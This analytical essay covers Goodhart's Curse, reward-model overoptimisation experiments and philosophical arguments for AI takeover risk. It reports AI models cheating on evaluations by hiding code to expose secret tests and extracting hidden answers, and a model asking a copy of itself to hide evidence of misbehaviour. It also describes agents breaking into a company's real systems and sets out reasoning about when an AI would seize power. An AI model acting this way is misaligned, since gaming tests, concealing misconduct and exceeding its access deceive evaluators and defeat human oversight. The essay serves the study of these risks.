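Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest holding every feature the proxy omits at its current level, so that any gain in the proxy is also a gain in true value. They also suggest updating the proxy as the world changes, so that it includes the features where extra resources currently do the most good. In Neth's example, a small increase in resources at the point (4, 1) raises *y* eight times as much as *x*, so people should switch from a proxy that rewards happiness to one that rewards beauty. If they always trade the least worthwhile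 feature for the most worthwhile one and hold the rest fixed, true value will reach its maximum.

This method assumes that people can work out how much each feature matters at every stage. Neth objects that if they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy. Holding omitted features fixed is just as hard if nobody knows what they are. Updating the proxy without holding them fixed works only if the AI doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the AI might destroy something valuable for a negligible gain in the proxy, the only way to guarantee no loss is to switch it off immediately.

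### Conditions and outcomes

| Proxy and conditions | What happens when an AI optimises it strongly |
|---|---|
| Omits a feature, and lowering that feature frees resources | The omitted feature falls to its floor |
| The same, and Actual Balance holds | True value ends below its starting level |
| The same, with compactness and a low enough floor | True value falls below any chosen level |
| Independent normal error, normal true value | True value keeps rising, but by less than the proxy |
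| Independent exponential error, limited true value | True value stops improving |
| Independent power-law error, limited true value | True value rises, then returns to the average without selection |
| Power-law error and true value, with a heavier tail for true value | The proxy remains a good guide |
| Heavy-tailed error that is worst for bad options | True value can fall to its minimum, or without limit if it has no minimum |

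The theorems don't determine which row describes a real AI. Measuring the tail of the error would require knowing the true value of options with extreme scores, which people don't know when they use a proxy. Kwa and colleagues looked for indirect evidence in the scores that reward models gave to tens of thousands of pieces of text. One result was ambiguous, but most looked light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are light-tailed too. They also searched for text with extremely high scores, but the best they found was so unlikely that producing it even 1 per cent of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. However, the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible texts, and light tails help little if the errors depend on true value.

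Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that real harm from over-optimisation is a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI. They think a proxy for a complicated human goal omits so much that its error is unlikely to have a lighter tail than the goal. They concede that the theorems cover only particular distributions and that nobody can know the tails in advance. That uncertainty justifies caution, but it isn't evidence that the tails are heavy. A heavy tail also isn't enough to make an AI's actions worse than random choice, because the errors would have to depend on true value in an unfavourable way too.

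The theorems also give little guidance on how much optimisation is too much. El-Mhamdi and Hoang compare two cases in which the proxy and true value have the same correlation, about 0.99999, and the errors follow the same power law. When true value is spread evenly between 0 and 1, selection starts to do harm at roughly the best option in 250. When true value follows a power law with a lighter tail than the error, harm starts only at about the best option in four million. Someone who knew only how well the proxy had worked on ordinary options couldn't tell which of these limits applied.

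## What happens when trained systems are pushed hard on a proxy

Researchers can partly test trained systems without knowing the true value of the options the systems choose. They optimise a system for a score that is easier to obtain, and track both that score and a more reliable one that stands in for true value.

### From human ratings to a training target

A reward model is a neural network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. People compare many pairs of answers, and the network learns to give the preferred answer in each pair a higher score. In the standard version, the gap between two scores determines the predicted probability that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer. A gap of 1 point gives a probability of about 73 per cent, and a gap of 3 points gives about 95 per cent.

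Developers can then use the network in place of people, who are too slow to rate every answer a language model writes in training. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the language model learns from its own answers, which change as training continues. The reward model may therefore have to score answers quite unlike any that people compared.

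Best-of-*n* sampling is a simpler method that leaves the language model unchanged. The model writes *n* answers to the same question, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Increasing *n* increases the optimisation pressure.

### The rise and fall of the gold score

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far each method can go before it does harm. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

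1. The gold model labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs.
2. Gao and colleagues used most of these labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
3. They optimised a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-*n* sampling or reinforcement learning.
4. They scored the resulting answers with both the proxy and the gold model.

The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Simple formulas described the gold score *R* in terms of *d*, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original:

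- For best-of-*n* sampling, *R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*).
- For reinforcement learning, *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*).

The original model's gold score is set to zero. The number *α* is how much the gold score would gain per unit of distance if nothing went wrong, and *β* is how quickly the gains shrink. Each method has its own values for both. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using results for *n* up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for *n* up to 60,000.

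With best-of-*n* sampling, the gold score peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to zero at twice that distance. If *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.2, the peak is at a distance of 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion answers, because the distance grows very slowly with *n*. With reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at *d* = *e*^(*α*/*β* − 1), and each training step can move the model further from the original.

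Independent, normally distributed errors would have slowed the rise in the gold score without reversing it, so something else must have caused the fall. Gao and colleagues mainly suspect extremal failure. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, a reward model might learn that longer is always better, and optimisation would then produce answers far too long.

### What moves the peak

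Larger reward models had a lower *β*, so the gold score peaked later and higher. In reinforcement learning, *α* hardly changed with the size of the reward model. If *α* is 1, reducing *β* from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a distance of 2.7 to 4.5 and raises the peak score from about 1.4 to 1.8.

The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because its answers were better to begin with. But its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This counts against the idea that a more capable model always exploits a reward model faster, though Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes.

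More training data for the reward model also helped, but they found no simple rule for how much it helped. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They treat the true values of answers as independent draws from a normal distribution.

1. A set of *M* comparisons covers at most 2*M* answers and reveals nothing about any others.
2. The most an optimiser could do with it is find the best of those 2*M* answers.
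3. The best of *N* normal draws is on average no more than √(2 log *N*) standard deviations above the mean.
4. The largest possible gain therefore grows roughly as the square root of log *M*.

If every answer is relevant to every question, their formula limits the gain to about 3.8 standard deviations with 600 comparisons and about 5.2 with 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises the limit by only 37 per cent. A similar limit, √(2*K*) standard deviations, applies to an optimiser that stays within a KL divergence of *K*. Once *K* exceeds about log *M*, allowing more optimisation can't raise the overall limit.

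Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion. The peak gold score followed the rule closely, though a formula using log *M* without the square root fitted the smallest proxy almost as well. The researchers used best-of-*n* sampling and a mathematical approximation to reinforcement learning, so nobody yet knows whether the rule holds for full training or for human preferences.

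### A gold standard that is also a model

In both studies, "true value" means the score given by a larger network, the gold model, which can itself be wrong. Gao and colleagues, for example, asked a language model what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 answers, according to a small proxy, was "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, which the proxy scored much higher and the gold model scored at −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a rambling description of a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the correct answer.

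A proxy trained on the gold model's labels may also share its mistakes. If both score confident nonsense highly, the gold score will rise when a human reader's opinion would fall, and the experiment will make optimisation look safer than it is. The gold model could also underrate good answers in an unfamiliar style. Gao and colleagues add that people's ratings may not match what they want either. In one earlier experiment, a robot hand trained on human feedback learned to look as though it was grasping a ball.

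The same rise and fall occurs in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods. The paper used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

### Rubrics, legal answers and robots

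Developers now often train models using rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. Another language model, the judge, decides which criteria each answer meets. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions with a cheap judge. Every 20 training steps, a stronger judge from a different company graded the models' answers to separate test questions.

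On the medical questions, the stronger judge's score for the largest model peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then fell, while the weaker judge's score kept rising to 72 per cent. The table shows the stronger judge's peak score for three sizes of model and its average score over steps 400 to 600.

| Parameters | Medical, peak | Medical, later | Science, peak | Science, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
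| 1.7 billion | 19.8% | 16.3% | 50.3% | 34.4% |
| 4 billion | 27.9% | 23.2% | 63.2% | 41.6% |
| 8 billion | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |

Yang and colleagues point out that even if the stronger judge was stricter, a fixed difference in strictness can't explain why one score fell while the other rose. They can't rule out that the stronger judge became less accurate as the answers changed. But the answers became more like templates, as we would expect if the models had learned that opening with a list of bullet points would satisfy a criterion such as "well-organized" whatever the content.

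Optimising a proxy doesn't always improve real performance at first. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a small experiment on legal reasoning in which accuracy fell from 50 per cent at step 15 to 33 per cent at step 45, while the proxy score rose. Step 45 was less than a tenth of the way through training. In a larger comparison of the model before and after training, 141 of 320 answers went from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right. The trained model wrote longer answers with more citations and legal jargon.

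Overall performance can also improve while a particular fault gets worse. *CriticHack* (2026) reports this for robots trained with a camera-based reward model. A researcher who checked only the overall success rate would have seen no sign of overoptimisation.

Not every flawed proxy leads to a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an error does no harm if it is the same for every answer, because it leaves their ranking unchanged.

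### Cheating in tests of ability

Reward hacking often takes a cruder form when a model can write and run programs. The model may tamper with the tests or look up the answers instead of exploiting a judge's taste. This makes it hard to tell how capable the model is, because test scores are proxies too.

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, ran into this problem in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

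METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model hid code in its early submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
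|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, and the upper end of the middle interval is over five years of full-time work. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but considers none of these figures reliable. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly, but excluding the attempt removes much of the evidence about long tasks. METR concluded from other test results and the general trend that the model was not significantly more capable than the best existing models at software and research.

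During a test, OpenAI agents broke into the real systems of the AI company Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

### Whether capability makes it worse

People who expect Goodhart's Curse to make powerful AI dangerous can fairly say that these systems found the errors in their targets without being shown them. They also expect the problem to grow as systems become more capable, but the evidence on that is mixed.

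*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two closely related DeepSeek models on tasks that involve using tools. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that, in this comparison, DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6 per cent of cases, while R1-Zero, a version with additional reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9 per cent. This suggests that training for results encourages hacking, but the evidence comes from only one pair of models, and *EvalSafetyGap* doesn't conclude that larger models hack more.

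*SpecBench* (2026) found the opposite trend in long programming projects. It compared agents' scores on tests they could see with their scores on hidden tests of the same program. Nearly all the agents did very well on the visible tests. The more capable agents did better on the hidden tests, so the gap between their two scores was smaller, though it never disappeared. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the middle-sized model's score fell furthest from its peak in both subjects.

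These results are compatible, because a more capable agent is better both at doing the task properly and at finding ways to cheat. Suppose a weak agent solves 40 per cent of its tasks honestly and cheats successfully on a tenth of the rest, or 6 per cent of all tasks. A strong agent that solves 90 per cent honestly and cheats successfully on half of the rest cheats on only 5 per cent of all tasks. The strong agent would look slightly safer by the overall rate, but it would be five times as likely to cheat on tasks that neither agent could do honestly. Tests for a trend should therefore include impossible tasks and report the results for them separately.

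### How far checking helps

Critics of the argument for danger can point out that researchers caught all these failures, and that a developer who stops training near the peak still gets a better model than the original. Yang and colleagues' stronger judge costs about 20 times as much as the cheap one, so it is too expensive to use at every training step but affordable for occasional checks. A developer could use such a judge to pick the best version of a model from several stages of training. This also optimises for the stronger judge's scores, but choosing among 30 saved versions applies much less optimisation pressure than hundreds of training steps would.

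Maier and colleagues object that nobody can know in advance where the peak will be. The experiments support this, since the score on medical questions peaked at around step 240, but accuracy on legal questions was already falling by step 30. A developer who checks often doesn't need to predict the peak if the damage is reversible. The objection is much more serious for a system that could do something irreversible between checks, or one whose work is too advanced for any available judge to assess.

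Better reward models also help, but size alone doesn't make one better. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight publicly available reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one designed to exploit the model. The models scored the good answer higher in 67.5 to 84.1 per cent of pairs, and one with 20 billion parameters did worse in most categories than several much smaller ones. Gao's result about size came from reward models of the same design trained on the same data.

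Another remedy is to keep updating the proxy with new feedback. If *α* and *β* stay the same, Gao's formula predicts that splitting reinforcement learning into *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each, will raise the final gold score by *βd* log *k*. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), updates restored the proxy's agreement with an expert model's judgements. But when the proxy learned only from the expert's scores, training overoptimised it again within 200 steps every time. This took longer when the proxy also learned from the expert's written comments.

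Yang and colleagues ignored a random selection of the rubric's criteria at each training step, so that no trick would always be rewarded. On science questions, the largest model fell 16.4 points from its peak when about half the criteria were ignored, compared with 21.5 points without this change. Like the other remedies, this reduced the problem but did not solve it.

METR found it partly reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly. It thought that if OpenAI's monitoring could catch this cheating, the monitoring would probably also catch more worrying behaviour, such as systematic attempts to gain power. But METR said it might be more worried by a future model that seemed to misbehave much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. GPT-5.6 Sol had already tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. If developers keep changing a model until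 their monitoring stops raising alarms, the absence of alarms also becomes a proxy.

### Exploiting a score and wanting it

A system can exploit its score without having a high score as its final goal, and Goodhart's Curse can occur even if the system doesn't want anything. The clearest case is best-of-*n* sampling, in which the language model never learns that its answers will be scored. Picking the highest-scoring answer is the only step that exploits the proxy's errors, but the gold score still falls.

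Training changes the model, but it doesn't necessarily make the score the model's goal. Maier and colleagues argue that a trained system almost never fully satisfies its training objective, because its data, size and training time are limited. It may instead learn something that happened to accompany success, like the network in the story that learned to recognise cloudy days rather than tanks. Likewise, a language model that opens every answer with bullet points may have learned only a habit. If the judge began to penalise bullet points, a model with only the habit would keep using them until further training changed it, whereas a model whose goal was a high score would stop as soon as it learned of the change.

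Some models seem to have learned more than habits. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that models in a coding environment began to cheat visibly only once they could predict what the flawed test would accept. But a model can predict a score without pursuing it. Some of the training that makes a model a helpful assistant seemed to improve its predictions while making it less likely to act on them.

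Even a model that deliberately cheats may want a high score only as a means to something else, as a student may cheat in an exam to get a job. METR thinks the wording of a task and its instructions can affect how often a model cheats. A learned tendency to finish the job by whatever means seem acceptable would explain this at least as well as a fixed desire for a high score. A better test would make the model choose between a high score and something else it seems to want, in many different settings.

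Reward hacking might also change a model's character more broadly. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported training models in the company's real coding environments, with extra training on specially written documents. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the models that learned to hack their rewards also showed strong and consistent emergent misalignment, like the models fine-tuned on insecure code.

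The same post describes an independent experiment that used only reinforcement learning and had a milder result. The model learned to hack and sometimes found new hacks in unfamiliar settings, but it didn't become broadly malicious. It mostly sought reward where it was fairly easy to get. The difference may be due to the written documents, the model or the tasks. If the milder result is typical, reward hacking is mainly a problem on tasks where cheating is rewarded. Anthropic's result is more worrying because it suggests that a flaw in a programming test could also affect how a model behaves when nobody is scoring it.

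## What arguments for AI danger need from the three claims

An AI that exploits its score can ruin an expensive training run without endangering anyone. To get from such a failure to a worthless future, the joint argument combines the three claims with the fragility of value, instrumental convergence and some reason to expect bad goals in real systems. We can find out how much each premise contributes by supposing it is false and seeing what still follows.

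### Removing one premise at a time

If orthogonality failed completely, every sufficiently intelligent mind would come to want what is good, and a superintelligence would be safe as long as what is good is also good for people. An AI not intelligent enough for this could still do enormous harm. If only the strong form failed, AIs with strange goals would be somewhat less efficient or harder to build, but someone could still build one by mistake. The argument for AI danger doesn't depend on a goal as odd as making paperclips. Many clever people have been cruel or greedy, so we don't need a theory of all possible minds to worry about an AI with the goals of a clever tyrant.

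If human values were simple, developers would know exactly which goal to give an AI, but they might still fail to give it that goal. Soares thinks that most of the difficulty lies in giving an AI any chosen goal at all, so his case would lose little if human values turned out to be simple. Carlsmith points out that the range of goals an AI could have doesn't show that we can't choose among them, just as being able to fire a gun at many targets doesn't show that we can't aim it.

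If values weren't fragile, an AI that took over with nearly the right values might produce a good future, though people would have no say in it. An AI with very wrong values would be as dangerous as before. Without Goodhart's Curse, a nearly correct goal would similarly be less dangerous, because a search would no longer tend to find the places where the goal is wrong. But if a goal is wrong almost everywhere, even a weak search will find its errors.

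Without instrumental convergence, people could usually switch off a misbehaving AI and repair it. The remaining danger would be harm that happened too quickly to stop or too quietly to notice. Without the likelihood claim, the conclusion would be only that AI could cause a catastrophe. That possibility is a good reason to test AIs carefully, as we do with new drugs, but it doesn't support a prediction that a catastrophe will happen.

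### How five arguments use the premises

According to *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, Bostrom concludes that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of an intelligence explosion. His argument combines orthogonality and instrumental convergence with the claim that the first superintelligence could bring all the Earth's resources, including people, under its control. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he uses orthogonality only to show that we "cannot blithely assume" that such a machine would share our values, and the weak form of the thesis is enough for that. Calling catastrophe the default requires more, and Bostrom's view that simple goals are easier to build into a machine than humane ones provides only part of the support needed, since developers will be trying to build in humane ones.

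Yudkowsky and Soares rely much more heavily on claims about what is likely in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Its fourth chapter is titled "You Don't Get What You Train For". The book's online *Resources for Chapter 5* list two central points: people aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem, and an AI is unlikely to care about us even slightly. If both are right, a superintelligence would have no practical or sentimental reason to keep us alive.

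Fragility is a fallback in this argument. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares return to the mind that lacks only a taste for novelty. They don't think this outcome is plausible, but they use it to reply to people who expect developers to come close to success.

Carlsmith doubts that AIs will have alien motives, because a language model learns human concepts before its developers begin to shape its goals, whereas our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness to care about. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), he adds that alien motives are mainly a problem in AIs that pursue long-term outcomes and optimise extremely hard for them, and that nobody needs to build such AIs. This is a good reply to the claim that safety requires perfect values, but it is less reassuring about what companies will build, because an agent that can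 pursue long-term projects without supervision would be very profitable.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell puts more weight on how hard it is to say what we want. He compares our position to that of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then found that he couldn't eat. In another example, which Thorstad (2026) quotes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, someone tells a superintelligent AI to find a cure for cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it has given every living person tumours to test millions of compounds. This argument depends on complexity and Goodhart's Curse, because the stated goal leaves out something important and a powerful search exploits the omission. Russell illustrates instrumental convergence with a robot told to fetch coffee, which has a reason to stay switched on because it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead.

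Carlsmith's own argument about power-seeking has six premises, all concerning the period up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AIs that act as agents.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of these misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
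5. The problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith makes each premise conditional on the earlier ones, so we can multiply their probabilities. If each of the six were 80 per cent likely, the conclusion would be about 26 per cent likely. Carlsmith doesn't mention the complexity or fragility of value in the argument, though either could support the premise that aligned systems are harder to build than misaligned ones. That premise also goes beyond the strong form of orthogonality, because it requires a good goal to add a lot of difficulty, while strong orthogonality is only the claim that a strange goal adds none of its own.

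Some arguments for AI danger don't depend on any of the three claims. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, distinguish the danger of misaligned goals from that of accidents and misuse. They cite a 2022 study in which researchers easily got a drug-discovery AI to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known. A language model might also guide a small group through making a pathogen. An AI that did exactly what its user wanted would make this danger worse. Even without goals of its own, AI could also harm society gradually, for example by spreading false news or increasing inequality.

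The table shows how strong a version of each premise the arguments need. "Possibility" means that something could happen, "ease" means that the bad result is at least as easy to produce as the good one, and "likelihood" means that it will probably happen in real systems. The weak form of orthogonality is a claim about possibility, and the strong form is a claim about ease.

| Argument | Capable AIs have bad goals | Human values are hard to specify | Near misses end in disaster | AIs seek power |
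|---|---|---|---|---|
| General case for caution | Possibility | Not needed | Not needed | Possibility |
| Bostrom | Likelihood | Ease | Not needed | Likelihood |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Likelihood | Not needed | Possibility, as a fallback | Likelihood |
| Russell | Likelihood | Likelihood | Likelihood | Likelihood |
| Carlsmith | Ease, plus incentives to build them | Not needed | Not needed | Likelihood, for some systems |
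| Misuse | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |

### Fragility and the incentive to take over

Fragility matters less to the arguments in the table than to many people's sense of how hard alignment is. Carlsmith thinks it often underlies the feeling that anything short of perfect alignment will be fatal, and in 2024 he tried to work out what it contributes.

He uses "fragility" for the general version of the claim, which applies to any two slightly different sets of values, including two people's. He separates it from the claim that agents who start out slightly different would still have different values after long reflection. If most agents would reach the same values on reflection, fragility could be true but rarely matter.

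Carlsmith thinks the optimisation probably has to be extreme for slightly wrong values to be dangerous. Paperclips are very different from what humans value, so even mild pursuit of them produces little that people want. But an AI that tried to be helpful, harmless and honest, with slightly wrong ideas of all three, might behave much like one with the right ideas unless it optimised very hard. He also warns that the paperclip maximiser brings in extra assumptions: it wants only one thing, it cares about the distant future as much as the present, and it always finds twice as many resources twice as good. An AI that could get 99 per cent of what it wanted from a few resources would have much less reason to conquer the galaxy.

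He then asks what fragility implies about the value of what an AI does after taking over, and about its incentive to take over when doing so is very easy and when it is difficult.

Fragility bears most directly on what happens after an AI has taken over. The AI no longer has to compromise with anyone, so it can optimise without restraint, and any mismatch between its values and ours has its full effect. Yudkowsky's original essay was about this situation.

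Whether the AI has reason to take over in the first place depends, according to Carlsmith, on five things:

- how good it thinks the best peaceful alternative would be
- how much it would value the world after a successful takeover
- how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way
- how likely it is to succeed
- how bad it thinks a failed attempt would be.

If takeover is extremely easy and there are many ways to do it, the AI can ignore the risk of failure and choose a method it doesn't object to. A tiny gain is then enough reason to take over. An AI that considered a human-run world 99 per cent as good as its own ideal might still take over for the last 1 per cent, so the argument works even if values aren't fragile.

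The argument that an AI would seize power if it easily could may apply even to an AI with excellent values, unless the AI objects to takeover as unfair or illegitimate. One of the two approaches to alignment that Yudkowsky describes would create an AI that wants exactly what people would want on reflection and lets nobody stop it from optimising the galaxies. That would still be a takeover, though a benevolent one. The fragility of value helps explain why we would probably dislike an AI's rule, but not why the AI would seize power.

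When takeover is difficult, fragility matters in a different way, because it affects how much the AI values a future run by humans. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at 0, and has no scruples. If it values a human-run future at 99, it should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 99 per cent. If fragility lowers that value to 5, a chance above 5 per cent is enough. People and AIs would then each see the other's victory as the loss of nearly everything, even if their values were quite similar.

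Carlsmith describes several ways to avoid this conflict. If ten AIs had to cooperate to take over, each might get only a tenth of the resources. Success would then be worth about 10 to the AI in the example, so it would need a chance of success above 50 per cent to make an attempt worthwhile. AIs that care mostly about finishing today's task, or about not breaking rules, would also have less to gain. People could make the peaceful alternative more attractive by credibly promising to share some power and resources with AIs. This would work well with an AI that could get most of what it wanted with few resources, but a modest share would do little to satisfy an AI that always wanted more paperclips.

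### A world with many competing AIs

Many people feel that fragility is less worrying when power is divided among many agents, even if none shares their exact values. Carlsmith shares some of this feeling but hasn't found a strong argument for it.

One argument against it is that sophisticated agents might bargain until they acted like a single agent with a combined goal, which could be just as far from ours. They might also divide the universe between them, as in the example of paperclips, staples and drawing pins. The hope that at least one agent would share our values doesn't help much either, if its values have to match ours exactly.

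On the other hand, competition might keep every agent from pursuing its goal to the extreme. Each might get most of what it wanted but not the last fraction, where small differences in values do the most damage. Carlsmith couldn't think of a convincing example of this. He is more interested in the idea that agents with different values produce something good by constantly having to deal with one another, as people in a society do. Nobody has explained why this should make the future better for someone whose values have no power in it. A balance of power is therefore a better reason to expect fewer takeovers than to expect a good future whoever holds the power.

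### Three versions of instrumental convergence

Most of the arguments in the table also need AIs to seek power. Thorstad thinks that their defenders have established only a much weaker claim. He distinguishes three:

- Goal Realization: some things, such as power, would help agents with many different goals.
- Goal Pursuit: many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: many are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

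Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for danger works only if AIs lack such scruples or easily override them. The only flaw in a slightly misaligned AI might be that it cares a little too much about whether people drink green tea.

Thorstad accepts that training can produce mistaken goals. In one experiment, an agent that was supposed to open chests learned to collect keys instead. But he thinks such examples mostly come from very simple systems, and that language models understand too much about morality to make similar mistakes on a catastrophic scale. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer sooner, it said no and gave sensible moral reasons.

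That answer is weak evidence of how the model would act. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were far more sophisticated than the one that collected keys, and they still did something obviously off limits. But Thorstad is right that this is far from trying to disempower humanity, and that someone who predicts the larger failure has to explain how AIs would get from one to the other.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

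In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, for most ways of assigning rewards to an agent's possible states, keeping more options open is at least as good as keeping fewer. Suppose an agent can either shut down, and stay in that one state forever, or enter a room with three states and remain in whichever it likes. If the agent is patient and the four rewards are all different, it will prefer the room unless shutdown has the highest reward, which happens in only a quarter of the ways of arranging the rewards.

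Thorstad objects that the theorem is about avoiding shutdown, which an AI could do without disempowering anyone. He adds that Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would also gather resources at other agents' expense. He also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's point that disempowering people might even reduce an AI's options, by leaving it with fewer agents to interact with.

One clever objection replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, which the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has 12 states and the room still has three, the best state will be in Dreamland in 80 per cent of arrangements. By the same reasoning as before, most agents should go to Dreamland and stay there, and developers could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. If we reply that a clever agent would see all these states as much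 the same, we can no longer learn much by counting states, which also weakens the original result about shutdown.

A defender of instrumental convergence doesn't need the counting argument. An AI that wants paperclips in the real world won't make any while it counts sheep, however many sheep there are. This argument is better, but it assumes that the AI has a goal of that kind, and the theorem was supposed to work without that assumption.

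Thorstad's last objection is that rearranging an agent's values tells us little about what it might easily have valued. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers describes a possible person, but not one he could easily have become. The same is true of an AI if its training reliably favours some values over others.

### When power is worth having

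Christian Tarsney is more sympathetic to the premise. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, he considers agents that maximise expected utility and whose goals are random, meaning that we have no reason to expect them to prefer one outcome to another. He counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for the possible outcomes.

He proves that if one position offers everything another does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose it. If the extra power could improve the agent's chances whatever its goal, as more money or computing power might, the agent is practically certain to choose that position and will even accept a small risk to get it. Survival fits this pattern fairly well, because a surviving agent can still do nothing, which is all a destroyed agent can do, and also has other options.

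Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. In such cases, there may be no fact about which option gives more power. For example, suppose there are ten possible outcomes. Option A lets an agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. Option B lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others.

| Agent | Chance of a good outcome with A | Chance of a good outcome with B |
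|---|---|---|
| Happy with nine of the ten outcomes | 100% | 92% |
| Happy with only one | 11% | 25% |

An agent that is easy to please chooses A, and one that is hard to please chooses B. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what random agents will do in every case like this.

The difficulty largely disappears when an agent could get nearly absolute power, because it could then bring about almost any outcome it wanted. Most agents of this kind would be tempted by such power unless they already expected a very good future or seeking it had serious downsides. When many agents limit one another and seeking power is risky, instrumental convergence may be of little use in predicting what an AI will do. The premise is therefore most reliable when takeover is easy, and on Carlsmith's analysis, the argument for takeover does not need fragility in that case.

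Tarsney also points out that one agent's power needn't reduce another's. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would happily accept anyone else's suggestion, each has complete power over the toppings. Power becomes a source of conflict when agents want different things and won't give way.

Thorstad and Tarsney disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Tarsney's theorems describe agents whose goals we know nothing about, and he doesn't claim that the goals of real AIs will be close to random. Thorstad replies that we know quite a lot about how people train AIs. On both views, the argument for danger depends on the likelihood claim, because instrumental convergence can explain why an AI with a bad long-term goal would seek power but can't show that it will have such a goal. Tarsney adds that we don't need precise figures to be concerned, since even a 50 per cent chance that the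 first superintelligence would seek power would be more than enough.

### How many experts know and accept these premises

Philosophers have examined instrumental convergence closely, but many AI researchers know little about it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, about two-thirds of them academics. Only 21 per cent knew the concept well or fairly well, while 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. But 51 per cent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs, so some respondents evidently accept something like the premise without knowing the literature on it.

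| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% |

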